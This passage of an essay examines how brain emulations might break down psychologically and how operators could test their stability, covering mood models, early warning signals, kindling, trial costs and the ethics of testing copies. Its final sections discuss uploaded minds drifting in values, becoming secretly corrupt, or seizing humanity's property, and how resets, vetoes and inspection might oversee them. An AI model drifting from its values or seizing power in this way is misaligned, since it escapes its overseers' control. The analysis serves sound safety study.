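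Another theory, by Giulio Tononi and Chiara Cirelli, is that waking life strengthens synapses overall and sleep weakens them. In mice, Luisa de Vivo and colleagues (2017) found that the contact area of synapses in the cortex was about 18% smaller after sleep than after time awake. If that area grew by the same proportion each waking day and never shrank, it would be 2.7 times as large after five days. Real synapses would probably reach a limit before then, but an emulation that learned all day would need some substitute for the weakening that happens during sleep.

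A safer choice for operators who only want more working hours would be to let the emulation sleep normally but run it ten times faster while it sleeps. An eight-hour night would then take 48 minutes of their time. The night would still use as much computing as before, but the emulation would wake up rested.

### A mood with two resting places

Some researchers think people can get stuck in depression because a mood system has more than one stable state. *A Dynamical Systems View of Psychiatric Disorders* (2024) proposes that health is one such state and that disorders are others in which a person can become trapped. The simplest equation with this property is

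dx/dt = x − x³ + c

Here x is mood and c is the pressure from circumstances, which is negative when life is hard. The x term pushes mood away from the middle, and the x³ term keeps it from becoming too extreme. When c is 0, mood can settle at 1 or −1, which we can call well and depressed. It can also balance at 0, but the slightest push sends it toward one of those two states.

A small disturbance from a resting point x fades at a rate of 3x² − 1. As c becomes more negative, the well state moves down towards the balancing point and the rate falls. The two points meet and vanish when the rate reaches zero, at x = 1/√3. Putting this value into the equation gives c = −2/(3√3), or about −0.385. By symmetry, the depressed state vanishes when c rises above 0.385.

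If one unit of time in the equation is ten days, the well state changes as follows.

| Pressure, c | Mood when well | Time for half a disturbance to fade | Downward push that causes depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.5 days | 1.00 |
| −0.2 | 0.88 | 5.3 days | 0.67 |
| −0.3 | 0.79 | 8.1 days | 0.45 |
| −0.38 | 0.63 | 37 days | 0.11 |
| Below −0.385 | none | none | none needed |

Just before the well state disappears, mood has fallen by about a third, but recovery takes ten times as long. After the collapse, returning c to 0 isn't enough to restore the person's mood, because the depressed state is still stable at that value. Life has to become much better than it was before the trouble began, or something has to push the person out of that state.

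An edit could change the equation itself. If the first term were 0.5x instead of x, either state would vanish once c passed 0.136 in size. The emulation could recover from depression more easily, but less hardship would make it depressed. If the edit removed the term, mood would have only one resting point and would follow circumstances without sudden jumps. Nobody knows whether real moods work this way, and one number can hardly describe them, but the model makes a prediction that researchers can test.

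### Looking for slower recovery

If recovery slows before a collapse, each mood should last longer, so a person's mood at noon should resemble their mood at nine more closely than before. Statisticians call this resemblance autocorrelation. The effects of disturbances should also accumulate and make moods swing more widely. Researchers call a rise in either autocorrelation or the size of the swings an early warning signal.

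Van De Leemput, Wichers and colleagues (2014), in *Critical slowing down as early warning for the onset and termination of depression*, examined autocorrelation and variability in the mood records of healthy people and depressed patients. People with higher levels of both were more likely to shift later, either into depression or out of it. The researchers concluded that mood may have alternative stable states with tipping points between them.

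Bos and De Jonge (2014), in *“Critical slowing down in depression” is a great idea*, objected that this was a comparison between groups. People whose moods change slowly might be more prone to depression all their lives, without their moods slowing further before they become ill. Van de Leemput's team agreed that someone should follow individuals through such a change.

Several teams then did so, usually by having people report their feelings on a smartphone for months. *Slow down and be critical before using early warning signals in psychopathology* (Helmich, Schreuder and colleagues, 2024) collects the results. In the table, a hit is a warning before a real shift in symptoms, and a false alarm is a warning in someone who had no shift. The figures are for rising autocorrelation, and the ranges reflect different ways of analysing the same data.

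| People followed | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 122 young adults at risk | 24–30% | 24–30% |
| 20 people with bipolar disorder | 25–36% | 16–25% |
| 43 people recovered from depression | 37–42% | 6–22% |
| 41 depressed people in treatment | 44% | 27% |
| 42 people recovered from depression | 0% | 0% |

The last study used a stricter statistical method and had gaps in its data. Among the young adults, the signal appeared as often in people who stayed the same as in those who got worse, so it couldn't predict who would worsen. The third row is the most encouraging. Suppose 20 out of 100 recovered patients are about to relapse, and the signal appears in 40% of them and 14% of the others. Eight people would get a correct warning, about eleven would get a false one, and twelve would relapse without any warning.

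A 2025 paper, *Critical Slowing Down in Momentary Affect as Early Warning Signal*, reached a similar conclusion about people who were stopping antidepressants. Warning signals preceded 32.9% of relapses. People who relapsed had on average more than three times as many signals as those who stayed well, so the signals seem to provide some information about the risk of relapse.

Bos and colleagues tracked 17 feelings in the bipolar patients. At least one feeling showed a signal before every shift into mania or depression. But autocorrelation also rose in an average of 4.3 feelings in patients who had no shift, compared with 5.6 before mania and 4.5 before depression. A signal raised the estimated chance of mania from 32% to 48%, while the absence of one was almost uninformative. Patients who had two shifts often had different signals before each.

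These results don't refute the two-state model, because mood can also collapse without slowing first. A bereavement might push someone straight from well to depressed, or circumstances might worsen too fast for slower recovery to show. Helmich and colleagues add that researchers may be measuring the wrong feelings or measuring too rarely. Ecologists have had similar trouble, with warning signals coming before only 13% of sudden changes in an analysis of 126 ecosystems.

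Some researchers still think better methods might help. According to Physician's Weekly, a 2025 paper by Cui and colleagues attributes some of the conflicting results to differences in method and sets out the assumptions a fair test must meet. Others have tried simpler signs. *Recurrence of depression can be foreseen by monitoring mental states* describes a check of 41 recovered patients' records for lasting changes in average mood. Such a change may simply be the start of the illness, but noticing it would still be useful.

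Engineers could read an emulation's state far more often than anyone can question a patient. That would solve the problem of sparse data, but they still wouldn't know which of billions of values to watch, and they would get no warning of a sudden shock.

### Whether one episode makes the next easier

According to the kindling hypothesis, a person who recovers is less robust than before, whereas in the two-state model recovery is complete. The hypothesis takes its name from experiments that began in the 1960s, in which researchers gave rodents a weak electrical pulse deep in the brain, usually for about a second. At first the animal froze for a moment. After about two weeks of repeated pulses, the same current caused a full seizure, as *Hyperexcitability* describes.

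The psychiatrist Robert Post suggested that mood disorders develop in a similar way. A first episode might follow a divorce, a later one might follow a minor quarrel, and eventually episodes might start without a trigger. *25 Years of the International Bipolar Collaborative Network (BCN)* argues that stress, mood episodes and drug abuse each make a patient more sensitive to all three.

Patients who have had many episodes relapse more often, but this is weak evidence for kindling, the idea that each episode makes the next more likely. Suppose half of patients always have a 20% chance of another episode and the other half always have an 80% chance. After a first episode, the average chance of a second is 50%. Most of those who have a second belong to the high-risk half, so their average chance of a third is 68%. For those who have a third, the average chance of a fourth is 76%. The average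 rises with each episode even though no patient's own risk has changed.

Kindling also predicts that major life events will matter less as episodes accumulate. Kenneth Kendler and colleagues (2000) followed more than 2,000 women for several years and found that the link between stressful events and new depressions weakened with each episode, up to about the ninth. But studies of bipolar disorder have been inconsistent, according to *Circuits Regulating Pleasure and Happiness in Bipolar Disorder*. Many also rely on patients' memories, and *The influence of life events on first and recurrent admissions* notes that people forget both life events and old episodes.

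Even a weaker link has two possible explanations. *Life stress and Bipolar Disorder* (Coelho Rocha, Cunha and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes growing sensitivity, in which smaller events are enough to cause an episode, from growing independence, in which episodes need no event. It also describes a bipolar patient whose later episodes still followed bad events, though one case isn't enough to show which explanation is right.

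The difference between kindling and fixed vulnerability would affect how to treat an emulation after its first episode. If the episode itself did lasting damage, restarting from an earlier checkpoint would undo it. If the original person was always vulnerable, the restarted copy would be just as likely to fall ill, and operators would have to change its circumstances or its brain.

Repeated edits might also have a kindling effect, with each edit disturbing the emulation's mood more than the last. The closest human comparison may be people who repeatedly take psychedelic drugs, which sometimes trigger mania. But *Psychedelic-induced hypomania and mania*, a 2026 review, found no study that directly tested whether repeated use makes later episodes easier to trigger.

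### When the patient can't tell

Psychiatrists call a patient's awareness of being ill "insight." Xavier Amador and colleagues (1994) found that nearly 60% of a large sample of people with schizophrenia were moderately or severely unaware that they had a mental disorder. This unawareness differs from ordinary stubbornness because a person uses the same brain to produce thoughts and to judge whether they make sense, so one fault can affect both.

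The sleep experiments show insight fading in people who began healthy. Waters and colleagues report that participants at first questioned the strange things they saw, then gradually accepted them as real, and later developed full delusions. Someone who says on the second day that the floor seems to be moving, and that they must be tired, is in better condition than someone who believes on the fifth day that a particular person is moving it.

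Asking an emulation how it feels would therefore help least when it is seriously ill and the check is most needed. A manic emulation might sincerely say it had never felt better. Suppose one emulation in ten is unwell, and 95% of healthy ones say they are fine. If 60% of the unwell ones also say so in the early stages, an emulation that says it is fine has about a 6.6% chance of being unwell, down from 10%. Once the unwell ones have lost insight and 95% of them say they are fine, the same answer leaves the chance at 10%.

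Bipolar patients often know the signs from earlier episodes, but Bos and colleagues note that patients usually recognise a new episode only after it has started. An emulation in its first episode wouldn't have that experience. It might remember reading about mania and still be certain that its excitement was justified.

Depression distorts self-report differently. Depressed people often know they are ill but may still believe their lives are hopeless and always will be. An emulation in this state might calmly ask its operators to delete it, with reasons that sound rational. The operators could instead pause it while they decide how to help, and it would not suffer while paused.

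## Predicting and testing for breakdown

To pause an emulation before it breaks down, its operators need to know what could go wrong and how to recognize it. They can rely on evidence about people only where it applies to emulations. They could also test copies directly, which nobody can do with people, but a trial long enough to be reassuring would be expensive and possibly cruel to the copies.

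### When human evidence carries over

Suppose somebody predicts that an emulation will break down, or stay well, because people do so in a similar situation. Three questions help to show how far to trust the prediction:

1. Does the emulation contain the mechanism that produces the effect in people?
2. Have people lived through the same condition, at about the same strength and for about as long?
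3. Would anybody notice the failure if it happened?

If a model lacks the relevant mechanism, a test result showing stability is as unreliable as one showing breakdown. For example, a model without whatever makes people need company might stay calm through years of solitude, but this would not show that the original person could have done the same.

When a condition goes beyond what people have experienced, evidence of harm is more useful than evidence of safety. People hallucinate after a few days without sleep, so an emulation with the same need for sleep would probably be seriously impaired after a month without it. But people who cope well with a year in Antarctica might not cope with fifty years there.

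A lack of reported breakdowns is reassuring only if somebody would have noticed and reported them. Some carers of Parkinson's patients saw changes in personality that the patients hadn't noticed, so a survey of patients alone would have missed them.

Suppose an emulated archivist, scanned at 40, works with emulated colleagues at 50 times human speed. For about the first 14 months of outside time, human evidence applies fairly well, because she has lived no longer than a 100-year-old person. After 20 months she is older than anyone has ever been, though her behaviour may not visibly change at that point. The failures to expect are rigidity and value drift, which develop slowly. Her colleagues might not notice them, since they would be ageing and drifting with her.

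A direct link between two adult emulations, such as Ann and Ben, would be outside human experience from the first day. The Hogan twins grew up with the bridge between their brains, and split-brain patients lost a connection rather than gaining one. If the emulations learn as people do, their brains should adapt to the new signals, but nobody can say how they would change. Operators would easily see runaway anxiety in the neural activity, but they could miss a gradual blending of Ann's values with Ben's unless they had known both of them well beforehand.

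The effects of the proofreader's edit to his dopamine response are easier to predict. Parkinson's patients show that more dopamine can create a craving for still more, and his emulation should share this mechanism if it models dopamine receptors and how circuits adapt to them. The match is imperfect because the patients' drugs reach a whole diseased brain, while his edit changes one circuit in a healthy one. A craving would show in his requests for further edits, even if he sincerely said he was fine. Operators could therefore predict that some minds edited this way will want further edits, but not what share of them will.

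### Failures that no psychiatrist has seen

Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote a 2008 roadmap to brain emulation, is fairly optimistic about recognising trouble. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, he says we roughly understand how human minds work, or at least the signs that something is seriously wrong, and that human minds usually fail in ways that are "human, all too human". He thinks the main question is whether an emulation would be human-like or merely "humanish", behaving like a person but working differently inside. He expects experiments to settle this, because researchers could check whether an emulation's responses have the same causes as a living brain's.

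The analyst who estimated in 2026 how fast emulations could run is more doubtful, because wrong update rules might push an emulation into states that no living brain can enter. Linssen and Koene (2025) likewise warn in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* that low-fidelity emulations might develop mental disorders not found in nature. The simulated fly's stuck smell circuit is a small example, since the living animal doesn't seem to enter that state.

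Sandberg's remark is convincing for an emulation that works as a brain does. Early emulations might not work that way, because engineers will have to fill gaps in their measurements. If they can't measure how a type of neuron changes over days, they might train an artificial network to supply the missing behaviour. The emulation could match the person for half a minute of conversation but slowly diverge over months, because the network would change it by rules that no brain uses. A participant in the dialogue worries that researchers could keep adjusting parameters until a bad model fitted the data well. Such an emulation would seem most human in the situations where its makers had data, and might fail in strange ways elsewhere.

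### Tests that need no human copy

Researchers could look for some of these errors before they scan a person. Sandberg has proposed a "neural pretty printer", which would convert an artificial network that performs a known calculation into a model of realistic neurons and fold that model into a three-dimensional shape. Researchers would then simulate a scan of it and try to recover the calculation. Because they know the right answer, they could identify any mistake that their methods introduce. But the test could miss errors caused by biology they had left out of the model.

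Brain organoids, small lumps of human neurons grown in a laboratory, would allow a test on real tissue. Davidad suggests recording an organoid's activity while it is alive, slicing and scanning it, and checking whether a model built from the scan reproduces the recording. An organoid has no behaviour to compare, though. To test memory, the dialogue's organiser suggests teaching a worm where to find food and then scanning it. If its copy went to the right place, the scan would have captured something the worm had learned.

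Tests on simulated worms are cheap and raise few ethical problems. They can show that engineers have copied neurons accurately, but they can't test for problems that worms don't have, such as mania or a loss of trust in friends.

### Comparing the copy with the person

Linssen and Koene propose a large battery of functional tests for the human copy. They define fidelity as how closely an emulation matches the original person, and would measure it in both the network's activity and the emulation's behaviour.

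Measurements of the network would include how often neurons fire, how the gaps between their spikes vary, how closely groups of neurons fire together and how the network responds to a stimulus. Some errors produce a recognisable pattern. For example, if a simulation advances in time steps that are too long, its neurons can fire in artificial synchrony, which fades as the steps get shorter.

Behavioural tests would compare the emulation's scores with the person's own. The N-back task tests working memory by having someone watch a series of letters and respond whenever the current letter matches the one a set number of steps earlier. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, people have to change their strategy as the feedback changes. Other tests cover planning, language, dexterity, social understanding and private memories. The emulation should match the person's scores even where they are low,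 so a dyslexic person's emulation should be dyslexic too.

Linssen and Koene suggest giving an initial battery of tests straight after the upload, because they expect the experience of being uploaded to change someone's personality and goals, which would make later comparisons harder to interpret. Testing this early is a sensible way to find copying errors, but wrong update rules would not yet have had much effect. A copy that couldn't form lasting memories might still do well at the N-back task.

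To learn about stability, operators would have to repeat the battery of tests after a subjective month, a year and a decade. After a decade, a changed score could reflect either a fault or ten years of life. Linssen and Koene call even a comprehensive battery "necessary, but not sufficient". They add that no standard battery exists and that nobody knows which scores should count as adequate.

### What copying makes possible

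Comparing an edited upload with an unedited copy would help to distinguish a fault from the effects of ordinary experience. Operators could start two copies from one checkpoint, edit one and give both the same surroundings. The copies would share the same genes, childhood and memories, so any later difference would come from the edit or from chance.

Chance matters because brains are noisy, and even two unedited copies would gradually grow apart. Suppose scores on a memory test vary between such copies with a standard deviation of 5 points. A loss of 2 points would be invisible in a single pair. With 100 edited and 100 unedited copies, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

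5 × √(2/100) ≈ 0.7 points

The same loss would now be almost three standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. Medical trials cannot compare groups of copies made from one person the day before.

Checkpoints would also let operators find out when a fault began. Suppose they saved a copy at the start of every year, and it broke down in its eighth. They could restart several copies from the fifth-year checkpoint in varied circumstances. If nearly all of them broke down again, the fault was probably already present, and the operators would try the third-year checkpoint next. If most stayed well, the operators would try the seventh-year checkpoint. Three rounds would narrow the origin to about a year, though several more copies would break down in the process.

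In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Carl Shulman (2010) extends his idea of testing mergers on copies to every kind of improvement. He imagines giving thousands or millions of copies different forms of education, or altering their software to mimic drugs, surgery and genetic changes. Experimenters would use the most productive copies as templates for the next generation and delete the rest. Shulman expects most of the alterations to leave emulations impaired or mentally ill.

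Operators could select people as well as edits. In Hanson's scenario, nearly all emulations are copies of a tiny number of exceptionally suitable people. This should help with stability, since people differ greatly in how easily they become ill. Suppose a fifth of 1,000 volunteers are robust, with a yearly hazard rate of 0.1% for breakdown, and the rest have a rate of 2%. If one copy of each lives for 100 subjective years, about 711 copies will break down and 289 will not. Copies of robust people will make up 63% of the survivors, about triple their original share, but the rest will be copies of less robust people who were lucky.

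The economist Bryan Caplan, reviewing Hanson's book on Econlib, asks why employers wouldn't mostly copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who never complain. Such people may well be stable, but a trial that counted complaints as a sign of instability would also favour people who hide their distress, and who might give less warning before breaking down.

### How much a clean record proves

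Suppose the chosen emulation gets through its trials without a single breakdown. By the hazard formula used for fast emulations, the chance of no breakdown in 300 subjective years is exp(−300h). Any hazard rate that makes this chance less than 5% is hard to believe after a clean record. The limit is

h = ln(20)/300 ≈ 0.01

So the hazard rate is below about 1% a year, with 95% confidence. But an emulation with a rate of 1% a year has only a 37% chance of lasting a century.

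| Subjective years without a breakdown | Highest yearly hazard rate still plausible | Chance of lasting a century at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 0.005% |
| 300 | 1% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 90% |
| 5,800 | 0.05% | 95% |

If an hour of an emulation's thinking costs $8,000, as estimated earlier, 5,800 years of trials would cost about $400 billion. Cheaper hardware would lower this cost, but early emulations would have to start work with far less testing.

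The 37% is the worst case consistent with the trial, and other evidence can make it unlikely. Suppose engineers think it equally likely that a copy is faithful, with a hazard rate of 0.03% a year, or faulty, with a rate of 2%. A faulty copy has a 0.25% chance of surviving 300 years, so if the copy survives that long, their confidence that it is faithful rises from 50% to 99.7%. The copy's chance of lasting another century is then about 97%. This estimate depends on the engineers having considered every serious possibility.

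Both calculations assume that the hazard rate stays constant. One copy that lives for 300 years and 300 copies that live for one year each provide the same total running time, but only the longer run can reveal faults that take more than a year to appear. Suppose a fault is harmless for 20 years and then causes breakdown at a rate of 5% a year. All 300 of the one-year copies would pass, but a copy with this fault would have less than a 2% chance of lasting a century.

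Only a long trial can reveal a late failure. A subjective century takes 20 years at a speed factor of 5 and five weeks at 1,000. Operators who can't wait could run one copy ahead of the others as a scout. At a speed factor of 5, a head start of ten subjective years would delay the working copies by two years and, if the scout broke down, give the operators two years' notice. At 1,000, the delay and the notice would each be less than four days. A single scout might also survive by luck. Early warning signals could add some information, though they have missed most relapses in depressed patients.

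Copies of one person are not independent trials in the way that 300 strangers would be. If Ann's copies all stay well for a year, that is good evidence about Ann, but weaker evidence about Ben. Statisticians often adjust for this sort of resemblance by dividing the number of trials, n, by 1 + (n − 1)r, where r is the correlation between them. Even if r is only 0.1, 300 copies count as

300 / (1 + 299 × 0.1) ≈ 10

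independent trials. As evidence about uploads in general, a clean year for 300 copies of Ann would therefore leave a hazard rate of about 30% a year plausible. The copies can also share circumstances. If none of them lost a friend during the trial, it would say little about how Ann copes with grief, however many copies took part.

### Trials that may drive somebody mad

Operators could make the trials harsher and cause the bereavements themselves. An emulation accurate enough to provide useful evidence about a person's stability may also be able to suffer from the test.

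In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) examines how researchers should treat emulations of animals and people. According to BioEdge, he advises them to treat every emulation as though its mind might be just like the original's. This is sensible because it lets researchers take precautions without waiting for a theory of consciousness. Gizmodo reports that he also suggests giving virtual painkillers to virtual mice. Painkillers would do little for an emulated person who had become terrified of their own thoughts, and sedating that person would end the trial.

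*AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) illustrates how testing could harm an emulation. In its thought experiment, a company builds an emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers and corrects its faults by trial and error. After the equivalent of several million years of incoherent processing, her mind resembles a dream or psychosis, and it takes about another million years to become coherent. The company then stages betrayals, bereavements and fake escapes to see whether she stays loyal. Whenever she makes the wrong choice, it erases her memory, adjusts her parameters and tests her again.

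Bradley and Saad identify ten wrongs in this treatment, including destruction, deception, brainwashing and confinement. They don't predict that a typical emulation will suffer all ten, and they don't think ethical testing is impossible. They also warn of "alien harms", forms of suffering that people can't undergo or even imagine. If a badly copied mind suffered in one of these ways, its operators might not recognise it.

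One defence is that the company could compensate Emma with a very pleasant life afterwards. Bradley and Saad reply that later kindness doesn't generally cancel an earlier wrong, and that a gift to one person can't repair a wrong to another. Their second point is especially hard to answer in the selection trial above, because even if the 289 successful copies lived happily for centuries, the 711 that broke down would get no benefit.

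Consent is a better defence. Medical researchers expose volunteers to risks for other people's benefit, and most of us accept this if the volunteers understand the risks and can leave. Before the scan, a person could agree to trials on their copies, and each copy would remember agreeing. But a copy might change its mind once it faced the trial itself, so it should be able to stop. Since a psychotic copy might not realise it was ill, the operators should also pause any copy at the first clear signs of breakdown. This is worth doing even though they would learn only how often such signs appear, not how often they would have led to lasting breakdown.

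Somebody would still need to look after the paused copies. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg says that flawed early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations "we have a duty to take care of". According to the article, researchers might not be allowed to switch them off, and it is uncertain whether they could store them while trying to make a better version. Storage is kinder than leaving someone psychotic, and a future treatment might help. But an indefinite pause is hard to distinguish from death if nobody intends to find or pay for a treatment.

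Opinions about deletion also depend on what people think counts as survival. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which philosophers considered a machine that destroys someone's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Over a third leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer towards the view that the person dies. A volunteer who holds the first view might regard deleting a day-old copy as no worse than forgetting a day. That volunteer would consent more readily, but this wouldn't excuse a trial in which the copy was terrified all day.

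### Whether a trusted person's copy stays trustworthy

Several proposals rely on copying somebody trustworthy and running the copy in conditions that no person has lived through. In 2023 davidad proposed uploading AI safety researchers and running them faster so that they could work out how to make advanced AI safe in time. The organiser of the *moonshot* dialogue finds this attractive partly because a mind that began as a human might be more reliably on our side than a language model.

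Shulman's superorganisms are groups of related emulations whose members are willing to be deleted for a shared aim. He thinks such groups could staff a government or enforce a treaty between countries that distrust each other. In 2012 the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested defining an AI's goals as whatever a simulated person would conclude after thinking for a very long time with vast computing power. The AI would only have to estimate that conclusion, so it might not have to run the simulation.

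| Proposal | Subjective time per copy | Main source of doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Davidad's fast researchers | years | whether the copies can learn correctly |
| Shulman's superorganisms | hours or days for many tasks | whether the template is loyal |
| Christiano's simulated thinker | possibly many lifetimes | whether values survive so much thought |

All three proposals must start with a trustworthy person. If scanning destroys the brain, the only candidates are people willing to risk death for an uncertain revival. A commenter on the dialogue thinks such volunteers would be unusual and possibly dangerous fanatics. Others reply that sane people have become astronauts and climbed deadly mountains, and that someone dying of cancer would have little to lose. Suitable volunteers probably exist, then, but Shulman's plan also needs them to accept deletion. People also earn trust while living among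 equals, under laws that can punish them. The 2026 analyst doubts that even a perfect copy would stay trustworthy in circumstances as strange as an emulation's.

The copy must then inherit the qualities that made the person trustworthy. Minor genetic differences and common drugs can alter judgement and personality, so the analyst thinks a slightly wrong copy might behave like someone drunk or psychotic. The functional tests would help here, especially for short tasks. They would help davidad's researchers less, because research requires years of learning. Davidad doubts that such copies could learn at all, and he no longer pursues uploading. He also thinks that even uploads with working plasticity would not be enough to save the world.

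The analyst also questions whether a human copy would be more trustworthy than an AI, since researchers can see more of what happens inside a language model and will have tested it more thoroughly. Operators could record every neuron of an emulation, but Linssen and Koene note that nobody can yet generally decode what patterns of spikes mean. We have much longer experience with people than with language models, though, which is an advantage for an unaltered copy in ordinary conditions. That advantage shrinks as conditions become less ordinary.

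Even an accurate copy has to stay trustworthy as time passes. Running it faster does no harm in itself, but gives it more time to change. Caplan calculates that if each generation of fast emulations had a 0.5% chance of seizing humanity's property, the chance in one human year would be about 40%. (He also expects employers to select such docile emulations that the danger would be slight.)

Shulman proposes replacing each copy with a fresh one from the same saved state before its values can change. This works well for an inspector who checks one shipment and doesn't need to remember it afterwards. If the job requires ten years of experience, the saved state has to include those ten years, along with any drift in its values. Frequent resets would also interrupt the long reflection that Christiano's proposal depends on, unless the thinker passed its conclusions to fresh copies in writing. Those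 copies could check each step, but they might also inherit a mistake that looked reasonable.

A copy can also stay sane and loyal and still be wrong. One commenter guesses that a community of unenhanced AI safety researchers, given a hundred years, would choose a plausible solution that didn't work and get everyone killed. Others ask why the researchers wouldn't realise that their solution was inadequate. Neither side has much evidence, and sanity trials can't settle the question because they don't test whether somebody is right about an unsolved problem.

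Using many copies makes a hidden flaw in the original more dangerous. Suppose five officials must all agree before a government can use a weapon, and each has a 1% chance of being secretly corrupt. The chance that all five are corrupt is one in ten billion if they are unrelated people, but 1% if they are copies of one person. Shulman proposes exhaustive psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of the software to establish the original's loyalties. These would reduce the 1%, but the copies would share any flaw the tests missed. Mixed teams, like the joint inspectors he proposes for treaties, would be safer.

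Augmentation is the hardest step to defend. Even small chemical changes can alter someone's character, and making that person far more intelligent is a much larger intervention. The analyst expects its effects to be harder to interpret than those of changes to an AI whose designers control its architecture. Giving an earlier copy a veto would offer only limited protection, because the augmented mind would be cleverer than the copy. Shulman adds that competition could force everyone to adopt changes that raise productivity at some risk of insanity or altered values.

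A trusted copy could instead gain abilities by using other programs through a screen. Its brain would remain unedited, so evidence about the original person would still largely apply. Its colleagues could also read everything the programs displayed. But the copy would gain less than it would from successful edits, and a less cautious rival might overtake it.
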